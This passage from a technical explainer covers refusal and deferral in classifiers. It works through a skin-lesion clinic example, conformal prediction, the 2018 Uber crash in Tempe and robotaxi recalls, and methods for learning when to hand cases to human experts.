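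*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combines errors on known classes and missed unknowns in one measure. The measure uses two thresholds, one on a novelty score and one on confidence, chosen together to give the best balance between the share of the system's labels that are correct and the share of all known-class inputs that it labels correctly. The researchers trained the same network in two ways. One version was better at detecting handwritten digits as unknown, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes. The other version scored better on the joint measure.

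By this measure, adding a second score helped a lot with far unknown classes but very little with near ones. Even the small gains may be overstated, because the search picks the best thresholds on the test data. It can always set one threshold so loosely that it refuses nothing, so a second score can't make the measured result worse, even if it is useless in practice.

### Ten thousand photographs

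The usefulness of a refusal depends on how common unknown classes are, although the measures in the table do not. Suppose the clinic's system has 95% coverage and a miss rate of 60%, which is typical of the simple scores described earlier. It receives 10,000 photographs, 1% of which show unlisted diseases.

| | Moles and melanomas | Unlisted diseases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 9,405 | 60 | 9,465 |
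| Refused | 495 | 40 | 535 |

Only 40 of the 535 refusals, about 7%, are true misfits. The other 93% are moles and melanomas, which are so much more common that refusing 5% of them produces more refusals than refusing 40% of the misfits. The other 60 patients with unlisted diseases still receive a wrong label.

The 535 refusals may still be worthwhile, even though only 40 of them prevent a wrong label on an unlisted disease. At the costs used earlier, 4 for each refusal and 100 for each label on an unlisted disease, the refusals cost 2,140 and prevent labels that would have cost 4,000. They also prevent some mistakes between moles and melanomas. If a label on an unlisted disease cost only 50, the prevented labels would have cost 2,000, and the refusals would be worthwhile only if preventing those other mistakes made up the remaining 140.

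The same system looks much better on a test collection with more unknown cases. If a quarter of the 10,000 photographs showed unlisted diseases, as in the 2019 skin-lesion contest, the system would refuse 375 known cases and 1,000 unknown ones, so 73% of its refusals would be unknown cases. Franc and colleagues note that more than half the images in common benchmarks are unknown, a share they call unrealistic. A builder should therefore recalculate such figures for the share of unknown cases expected in use.

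The most direct test is to run the system on consecutive real cases, with none removed. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* describes a program for 184 skin disorders that matched dermatologists on selected hospital images. It did worse on 340 consecutive images from remote consultations because some showed disorders outside its training. It also did worse on 1,282 images from an internet forum about skin cancer, because the image quality was poor. A clinic that sees such a drop should find out which cause is responsible, since better photographs would help only if the problem is image quality.

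### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system gives a set of labels, rather than one label or a refusal, and the set will contain the right label in at least, say, 95% of cases.

Suppose the clinic has 999 photographs of moles and melanomas that it didn't use for training. It gives each photograph a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high score means the correct label fitted badly. It takes the 950th lowest score as the cut-off. For a new photograph, the system calculates the same score for every label, and the prediction set contains each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

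The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 999, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the correct label. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will produce large sets.

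If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. A photograph with a 97% probability of being a mole gets the set {mole}, and the out-of-focus mole, at 55% and 45%, gets both labels. A more accurate classifier might have a cut-off of 0.3, so a label would need a probability of at least 70%. The out-of-focus mole would then get an empty set.

An empty set means that every label fits worse than the correct label did for about 95% of the earlier photographs. Here the photograph is only ambiguous, so the empty set doesn't show that none of the labels applies. The meaning of an empty set depends on what the score measures. If the score measured the distance from the typical mole or melanoma instead, an empty set would be better evidence that the photograph shows something the labels don't cover, though some ordinary moles and melanomas would still produce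 empty sets.

The 95% is an average, so like an overall error limit, it can hide failures on melanomas. If the clinic has enough melanomas, it can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the single-label sets alone. If 60% of photographs get both labels, those sets always include the correct one, so all the errors fall on the other 40%, and one in eight of the single-label answers could be wrong.

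The guarantee does not cover unknown classes. The correct label for a Merkel cell carcinoma isn't on the list, so no set can contain it. If the classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 99%, the set is {melanoma}, which looks like a reliable answer. The counting argument also fails, because the 999 earlier photographs include no unlisted diseases.

A builder can apply the same method to a novelty score, which guarantees that the system refuses at most about 5% of known inputs on average. The guarantee does not limit the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. Even a score made of random numbers would meet it, while refusing only about 5% of unknown inputs. Xie and colleagues' program can add "new label" to its sets, but it relies on the assumption that future cases, including those with new diagnoses, resemble the records.

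### Finding the decisions most likely to be wrong

Even with a fixed threshold, some of the system's decisions are more doubtful than others. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) propose a score for ranking them, so that someone can recheck the most doubtful. The score depends on whether the system labelled the input or refused, because a label is wrong if the input belongs to an unknown class or a different known one, while a refusal is wrong only if the input belongs to a known class.

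Suppose the estimated probabilities for a photograph are 70% mole, 20% melanoma and 10% unknown. If the system labels it "mole", the risk of error is 20% + 10% = 30%. If it refuses, the risk is 70% + 20% = 90%.

The calculation can fail on a badly blurred image of a mole. If the image's features lie far from every known class, the estimated probability of an unknown class is close to 100% and the refusal looks safe. Erlygin and colleagues therefore add a penalty for refused inputs that are too poor in quality to suggest any particular class, known or unknown. The final score is a weighted sum of the three risks and this penalty. They choose the weights using a separate set of decisions whose errors are known.

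They compared it with the earlier method that Erlygin and Zaytsev had adapted to text, using the same scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). With thresholds that let through 20% of unknown inputs, the new method scored 0.91 on a collection of faces, compared with 0.73 for the earlier method, and 0.94 on photographs of whales and dolphins, compared with 0.83. The improvement was statistically clear on five of the nine collections tested. The new method was clearly worse on one, a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, where it scored 0.66 compared with 0.77.

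Most of the benefit came from choosing the weights. With equal weights, the score on the faces fell from 0.83 to 0.44 when the threshold let through 10% of unknown inputs. But tuning the weights can also do harm. Almost all the errors on Yahoo Answers were needless refusals, so the tuned weights were good at finding those. For unknown questions that had wrongly received a label, the AUROC was 0.20, far worse than chance, so those errors tended to be near the bottom of the list for rechecking. In the clinic, they could be the most harmful errors. The clinic should therefore choose the weights according to how much harm each kind of error does, as Erlygin and colleagues suggest. They didn't test whether the weights still work after the known classes or the harms change.

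### Signs of trouble in use

A final test shows only how the system performed on the day of the test. After that, the refusal rate is the easiest thing to monitor, because it needs no labelled cases. A sudden rise is often caused by a new camera or a change in how staff take photographs.

The refusal rate is much less sensitive to new diseases. The system in the example refuses 5% of known inputs and 40% of unknown ones, so if π is the share of inputs that are unknown, its refusal rate is 5% + 35% × π. If unlisted diseases triple from 1% to 3% of cases, the rate rises from 5.35% to 6.05%. In a week with 1,000 photographs, chance alone typically moves the rate by that much. A new disease that the system always labels "mole" would lower the rate slightly. A steady refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and the clinic should also track the average novelty score and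 the share of each label.

Refusals may also be concentrated in one group of people. If the system refuses 23% of patients with dark skin and 3% of everyone else, and a tenth of patients have dark skin, the overall rate is still the planned 5%. The clinic will notice the disparity only if it counts refusals separately for each group. A looser threshold for patients with dark skin would even out the rates, but it would give more of them labels that may be unreliable. Adding more photographs of dark skin to the training data would be a better remedy.

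The clinic cannot find confident errors from either count, so it has to audit labelled cases. The audit has to be fairly large. In the example, 60 of the 9,465 labelled photographs show unlisted diseases, so a random sample of 100 has a 53% chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 500, the chance falls to 4%. Checking only the least confident labels would take less work but would miss a disease that the classifier confidently calls a mole.

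The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number. Several confident errors on the same disease suggest a missing label. If two pathologists independently review each audited case and keep disagreeing about one kind of patient, such as children, the label may no longer have a single meaning, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

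## What the system does after refusing

The safety of a refusal depends on what the system does next. When the clinic's system refuses to label a photograph, the patient can usually wait for a doctor. A self-driving car that can't classify the object in front of it is still moving, and must immediately brake, steer or carry on. In 2018 a test car killed a pedestrian even though its software had a label for unknown objects.

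### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

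| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stays where it is |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays where it is |
| 3.9 | vehicle | continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between staying put and continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays where it is |
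| 2.5 | bicycle | continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go by combining the object's previous positions with the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane.

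The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded an object's previous positions whenever the label changed, so after each change it treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no known movement. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing there even if it had labelled her a "pedestrian". But if that label had stayed the same, the software might have predicted her path from her movement.

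By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car had until a little over two seconds before impact to start braking and still stop in time within Uber's braking limits. At that point the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, when avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. It then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It expected the operator to intervene, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The software then planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

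The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that comes with supervising automation, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

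Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the radars. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes hard at once even when it can't avoid a collision. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of any one change, because the new software also labelled the woman correctly. But the braking change would have helped even with the old labels. By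 a rough calculation, a car that began braking under the new rules 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit her at about 23 mph.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a recent example of such braking, in which one of the company's robotaxis slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian who had emerged from behind a stopped vehicle. An impact at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17 mph.

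### Labels broad enough to act on

Uber's "other" label could apply to almost anything, but the system's response to it suited only a stationary object. A better fallback would have been "object moving into the lane", which fits a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle and is enough to justify slowing down.

A broad label is more likely to be right than any of the narrower labels it covers. Suppose a classifier gives an object a 40% probability of being a bicycle, 35% a pedestrian and 25% a vehicle. Together, these give "road user" a probability of 100%. That total assumes the object is one of the three, so the classifier would also give "road user" 100% for a bin rolling across the road. Detecting movement from the object's successive positions is safer because it doesn't depend on a label.

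Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *VOLA* that even a reliable "unknown" label doesn't determine what a car should do. A deer and a fallen mattress may both be unknown, but hitting the deer is worse. Their system ranks each point in the image from 0 to 6 for how suitable it is to drive on and from 0 to 4 for how serious a collision with it would be, without naming objects. On the collision scale, unprotected people and animals get a 4, cars and trucks a 3, walls a 2, light obstacles a 1, and places with nothing to hit a 0.

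The system uses the internal features of a vision-language model, which has learned about many more objects than the driving data contain. On real photographs of unexpected obstacles, such as animals and lost cargo, it gave the right collision rank 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.1% for the best network that learned from images alone. This is a useful improvement, but a car would still often act on a wrong rank, and the average doesn't show how often the system ranked a person or animal too low. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on images, not in a moving car.

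A system can also return a set of labels, as conformal prediction does. The set {pedestrian, bicycle} is more informative than "road user" because the software can predict a path for each and prepare for both. A set would also have suited the Tempe car, whose software switched between labels as if each new one had ruled out the last. Returning a set helps only if the next program or person can use more than one label, and the set should include "something else" when the object may not fit any of the system's labels.

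In the clinic, "growth that needs a biopsy" would cover both melanoma and Merkel cell carcinoma. A broader label is less helpful for the child's tumour. Everyone can agree that it is a growth of pigment cells, but a surgeon can't decide from that how much tissue to remove.

### An action that suits every candidate

Sometimes the possible labels have little in common, but one action is acceptable for all of them. Suppose a car detects something that could be an empty bag or a person, and the designer assigns these costs:

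| Action | Empty bag | Person, detected early | Person, detected late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow gently | 2 | 10 | 600 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the car detects the object early, slowing gently leads to a loss of at most 10 whatever the object is, and it has the lowest average loss whenever the chance that the object is a person is above 0.2%. If the car detects the object late, slowing gently does little to protect a person, so hard braking has the lowest average loss once that chance passes about 3%. A designer who wanted to limit the worst possible outcome would make the car brake hard even below 3%, but it would then brake hard for many bags.

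An uncertain system should therefore take a mild action early, before only drastic ones are left. In Tempe, the car could have begun slowing as soon as it detected an object of uncertain type moving across the road.

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share information, suggests generating several plausible futures for an unfamiliar road user and choosing an action that works in all of them. But nobody has yet demonstrated a driving system that uses language models to understand the scene and reason about other people's behaviour, then plans a path in real time. The paper predicts faster progress from systems that combine learned predictions with fixed safety rules and fallback manoeuvres.

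### Gathering more evidence

Looking again makes sense when waiting would do little harm and the result could change what the system does. A clinic can retake a blurred photograph. A car approaching an object can keep observing it, but should slow down while doing so. Uber's one-second delay also allowed time to gather evidence, but the car travelled about 60 feet in that second.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a car that sends objects with low-confidence labels to a larger model in the cloud. In validation tests, the car's own model detected 71% of unknown objects and recognised 83% of known ones. The car would therefore fail to send about three in ten unknown objects to the cloud. With a looser threshold, it would send more of them, but also more familiar objects.

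Many requests for help can also arrive at once. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but the requests formed a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation.

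A system that seldom asks for help can still overload its staff if one cause affects every car. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and a power cut raises the number of requests from 10 a minute to 60. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request is answered in five minutes. The builder should plan for such peaks and decide what a car does if it gets no reply.

### When stopping is dangerous

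Stopping is safest when the system can leave a case unfinished without harming anyone. A program can leave a photograph in a queue, and a car may be able to pull off the road. But a car that stops in traffic can endanger or delay other people. Fortune (2025) reported that during the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) describes robotaxis blocking intersections after a fireworks show on 4 July, leaving some people stuck behind them for over three hours.

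Sudden braking can also cause a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated cars made by Zoox, another robotaxi company, and found that they had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled its software in March 2025 because it could make the cars brake unnecessarily hard. In one case described in a filing with NHTSA, a Zoox test car in San Francisco braked after wrongly predicting a collision, and a motorcycle hit it from behind.

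Uber therefore had reason to worry about false alarms, although delaying the brakes without alerting the operator was a poor solution. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The result might not hold at the 45 mph limit that applied before the crash.

A stopped car also needs a safe rule for moving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault that could make a stationary Zoox car lose information about a person it had already detected, as in Tempe, and drive off while the person was lying beside it. A car that has stopped for an unclassified object should keep that object in its records until it has evidence that the way is clear.

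### What robotaxis do with uncertain hazards

Much of the specific public evidence about current robotaxis comes from recall filings, which describe failures and omit the many trips on which the software worked. In some of these failures, the car had already detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident in April 2026 on a road with a 40 mph limit. An empty Waymo car detected water that might have been too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Better detection would not have fixed this, because the mistake was in how the car responded. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when the risk of flooding was high, which amounts to refusing the trip before the car meets the hazard.

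On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's update improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so they can act before the classification is certain.

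Less than five months after that update began, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain label, but a car that slows down can still enter a closed lane.

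Other recalls involved hazards with unusual shapes or no solid surface. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles*. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports a recall over smoke, which a car may detect even when there is nothing solid to hit.

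Zoox also runs a separate collision checker, which uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main system's planned path is safe (Zoox, 2026). The checker can veto the plan, according to The Next Web (2026). A checker like this can correct a bad decision that follows from a wrong label. It protects less if both systems miss the same object, or if the car has no safe alternative by the time the checker intervenes.

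### When the label set needs a new category

If a system keeps refusing similar cases, the builder should ask whether a label is missing. The builder can start by grouping refused inputs with similar features, though most refusals may have nothing to do with missing labels. In the earlier example, only 40 of the clinic's 535 refused photographs showed unlisted diseases. If 12 of those 40 showed Merkel cell carcinoma, they would make up about 2% of the refusals, and the largest groups might be blurred photographs or pale moles.

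Someone therefore has to label a sample from each group. If ten randomly chosen members all have the same disease, the clinic can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the group has it. The clinic's audits of labelled photographs can also reveal missing labels.

Standard methods for choosing what to label may work against the search for new categories. The method in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyu and Beksi, 2026) is designed to spend a limited labelling budget on known classes. It first removes inputs with high energy, which probably belong to unknown classes, and then selects the most informative of the rest. This saves money when the label set is fixed. A builder doing that search could use the same first step but send the removed inputs to an expert.

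A program can also form new categories by itself, but it may then merge different things or split one thing in two. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that learns to recognise a user's possessions and pets from conversations. If it mistakes a new dog for a familiar one, it adds false information to the familiar dog's record. If it mistakes a familiar dog for a new one, it splits its information about that dog between two records, an error the paper calls "concept fission". The Tempe software made a similar error each time it changed an object's label and started again as if the object were new.

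To reduce these errors, the assistant gives more weight to recent memories when comparing a new object with known ones, since appearances change. It also regularly looks for pairs of very similar records that may need merging. The clinic could check its groups in the same way, because two of them might contain the same disease photographed with different cameras. But whether two records describe the same dog is a matter of fact, while pathologists may have to decide whether two kinds of tumour should share a name.

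A new category is worth adding if it would change what happens next. Merkel cell carcinoma needs different treatment from melanoma, so a separate label could be useful even if both lead to a biopsy. In Tempe, the label set already included pedestrians, and one of Uber's repairs was to change how the software predicted their movements. Adding a "person pushing a bicycle" label would have achieved little if the software still never predicted that such people would cross mid-road.

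Once the clinic has enough examples of a new class, it has to retrain the classifier on old and new examples together, since training on only the new ones could make the classifier worse at the old classes. The clinic must also set the refusal threshold again, because fewer cases now belong to unknown classes. It can no longer use photographs of the newly added disease to represent unknown diseases in its tests.

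The old training labels may also need changing if the new category splits an existing one. If the clinic left Merkel cell carcinoma out of its training data, adding it doesn't affect the photographs labelled "mole" or "melanoma". But suppose the clinic has been adding children's cases and now wants a separate label for Spitz tumours. Of its 2,000 photographs labelled "melanoma", 40 show Spitz tumours, and it adds another 40 labelled "Spitz tumour". If the clinic doesn't relabel the first 40, half the Spitz tumours in the training data will have each label, and the classifier will learn to give each label a probability of about 50% for these tumours.

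Re-examining all 2,000 cases would solve the problem but might cost too much. Checking only the photographs most similar to the new examples would be cheaper, but would miss Spitz tumours that look different. Another option is to treat each unchecked "melanoma" label as "melanoma or Spitz tumour" and minimise

−log(p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. If it gives a photograph 30% for melanoma and 60% for Spitz tumour, the penalty is 0.11. With the old label, the penalty would have been 1.20, which would have pushed the classifier back towards "melanoma". The disadvantage is that the unchecked photographs no longer help the classifier to tell the two apart, so the clinic needs enough rechecked examples of both.

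A photograph may not contain the information needed to choose the new label. A pathologist might have to find the stored tissue, and if the new category depends on how the tumour behaves, someone also has to find out what happened to the patient. For recent cases, the outcome may not be clear for years.

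## Handing the case to a person

The doctors who take over refused photographs make mistakes too. If the doctor on duty is less likely than the system to get a diagnosis right, passing the photograph on makes an error more likely. *Deferral* is refusal in which the decision to pass a case to a particular person, or to another program, depends on how accurate that person or program is.

### The deferral rule

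Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking the person costs c. Let p be the probability that the model's best label is right, and q the probability that the person would be right about the same case. Keeping the case costs 1 − p on average, and handing it over costs (1 − q) + c. The system should therefore defer when

q − c > p.

If the model's label has an 85% chance of being correct and the available person is right about such cases 80% of the time, the system should keep the case even if asking takes no time or effort, because handing it over would raise the chance of an error from 15% to 20%. Chow's rule with a threshold of 90% would hand the case over. It would also keep a case where the model's label has a 92% chance of being correct, even if a specialist could answer with 99% accuracy and the burden of asking were only as bad as a 2-percentage-point increase in the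 chance of an error.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named this approach *learning to defer* in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They proved that plain refusal is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. If a doctor is right about 80% of all photographs, whatever they show, and consulting the doctor adds no further loss, each refusal has an expected loss of 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 80% gives the right decisions. No single threshold works when the doctor's accuracy varies between photographs. In their example, a model may be bad at recognising melanoma without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often for that group.

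The rule also changes the clinic's thresholds. With a fixed refusal cost of 4, the system refused when the probability of melanoma, m, was between 0.04 and 0.60. Suppose instead that asking a doctor costs 3, and that the doctor misses 10% of melanomas and mistakes 5% of moles for melanomas, whatever the photograph looks like. Deferral then costs

3 + 100 × 0.10m + 10 × 0.05(1 − m) = 3.5 + 9.5m.

The lower threshold barely changes, but the upper one falls from 0.60 to 0.33 because the doctor's misses matter more when melanoma is more probable. For the out-of-focus mole, which has a 45% probability of melanoma, the expected loss is 7.8 for deferral and 5.5 for the label "melanoma", so the system should now give the label unless someone can take a sharper picture.

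### Learning when to defer

To train a deferral rule, a builder needs past cases that record both the correct label and the person's answer. Training the rule together with the classifier can work better than training the classifier first, training a second model to predict when the person is right, and comparing the two confidence scores. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how training them separately can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In its example, the person is always right about the larger of two groups, and a straight boundary can separate the labels only in the smaller group. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits a compromise boundary and does badly on both. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

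Training them together raises a technical problem. The aim is to reduce the number of errors the whole system makes, but a tiny change to a network's parameters usually leaves that number unchanged, so the training program can't tell which changes are improvements. Builders therefore minimise a smoother penalty, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's outputs and use

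−log s(correct label) − [person right] × log s(defer),

where s is the softmax probability of an output, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right about that example and 0 if not.

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it produces the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. With an inconsistent loss, the system may settle on a worse rule however much data it gets. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent. At the minimum, a label with true probability η gets a softmax probability of η/(1 + q), and "defer" gets q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the person is right. Dividing by the same number preserves the order of the options. If two labels have true probabilities of 60% and 40% and the person is right 70% of the time, the three outputs are 35%, 24% and 41%, so the system correctly defers.

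Consistency guarantees less for real networks, which have limited flexibility. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimising this loss, or several of its successors, is not guaranteed to find a rule that makes no errors, even when the network could represent one.

### Several people, and people who change

When several people are available, the system should compare its own accuracy with the highest value of q − c among them. Adding people should therefore never make the best possible system worse, but Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that it can make a trained system worse. They tested a network on ImageNet with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on five breeds and 75% of the time on other dogs, and did no better than guessing on everything else. The whole system's accuracy fell as they added experts.

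The reason is that each label's true probability is divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, the labels with true probabilities of 60% and 40% get softmax probabilities of 33% and 22%. With ten such experts, they get 6.7% and 4.4%. The order is still correct, but a network trained on limited data can easily miss such a small difference.

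Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward only one correct expert per example, the one the network already rates highest. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object that training then lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so a rare-disease specialist whose score starts slightly lower may never catch up. They instead estimate the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately. On pictures of clothing, this beat the extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss in all 36 matched comparisons. Separate estimates are also easier to audit, since a clinic can compare each doctor's estimated accuracy with that doctor's record.

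A person's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system accounts for the time and the person's recent record. In a test on small photographs, with a simulated person modelled on a real annotator whose accuracy fell sharply, this raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was similar when they replayed the annotator's actual answers. On chest X-rays the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836, but for that test they exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

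Such a system learns about a doctor only from the cases it hands over. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an algorithm for experts whose availability changes. The algorithm chooses at random in a small share of cases and learns only whether the chosen answer was right. In a clinic, it would be safer to restrict the random choices to cases where the doctor and the model seem about equally good. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass questions to experts with limited capacity, and uses the experts' answers to learn how accurate the language model is. A queue makes each handover take longer, so a busy clinic's system should keep more cases.

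An hourly record of each doctor's accuracy can also be used to monitor staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using it only for the deferral decision.

### When the person may not know either

All these methods learn the person's accuracy from past cases. If a class is missing from the records, they contain no answers about it, right or wrong. Let u be the probability that a case belongs to an unknown class, and let q₁ and q₂ be the person's accuracy on known and unknown classes. The model can only be right if the class is known, so the system should defer when

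(1 − u) q₁ + u q₂ − c > (1 − u) p,

where p is now the model's chance of being right if the class is known. Suppose p is 95%, q₁ is 90%, u is 10% and asking costs 0.02. Deferral is then worthwhile only if the person recognises more than 65% of unknown classes, and the training data provide no estimate of that figure.

The clinic's earlier calculation set the loss from refusing an unlisted disease at 4, which assumes the doctor always recognises it. In the 2019 skin-lesion contest, dermatologists recognised only 26% of the images that fell outside the list. If the clinic's doctor does no better, and the loss from a missed case is still 100, the average loss from refusing an unlisted disease is 4 + 0.74 × 100 = 78. For a photograph with a conditional risk of 1, in a clinic where 1% of cases are unlisted, the likelihood ratio needed to justify refusal rises from about 3.1 to 13.5. With a doctor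 who recognises 90% of such diseases, it would be about 3.5. The dermatologists in the contest saw only images, so a doctor who can examine the patient should do better.

The doctor can protect the patient without naming the disease, by noticing that neither label fits and ordering a biopsy. The clinic should therefore measure how often doctors notice a misfit as well as how often they name the disease, for example by mixing cases whose diagnosis occurs only once in its records into the doctors' ordinary work. If a doctor notices 20 misfits out of 30, the true rate could be from about 49% to 81%, so the clinic may have to pool the results of several doctors. Madras and colleagues suggest that a system can learn from the decisions of many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes.

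A second opinion also adds less when the person and the AI system make similar mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was uncertain about. A doctor's average accuracy over all cases will therefore overestimate their accuracy on the cases the system hands over.

The child's tumour causes a different problem, because learning to defer treats an answer as correct when it matches the recorded label. Suppose the pathologist who labelled the records judged tumours by how their cells look. A colleague who judges them by how they are expected to behave will then appear inaccurate on children, and the system will learn to send children's tumours to people who share the first pathologist's definition. Everyone who sees these cases will agree, so the clinic won't see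 the disagreement that should have warned it about the label. To prevent this, the clinic could send such cases to two pathologists who use different definitions and ask each to record the reason for the diagnosis.

### What to tell the reviewer

The system could pass on the photograph alone, the labels it was considering, or its reason for refusing, and each choice can affect the doctor's answer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* contains a possible example of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In that study, a second radiologist made the final decision on mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had read first.

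| First reader | Cancers found by first reader | Cancers found after second reader | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 80.8% |

The AI and the human first readers found almost the same share of cancers, but the second radiologists found far more additional cancers after a human first reader than after the AI. They may have trusted the AI when it reported nothing, or the cancers it missed may have been harder for people to see. The difference in final accuracy is weaker evidence of bias, because the AI had raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers corrected some of them.

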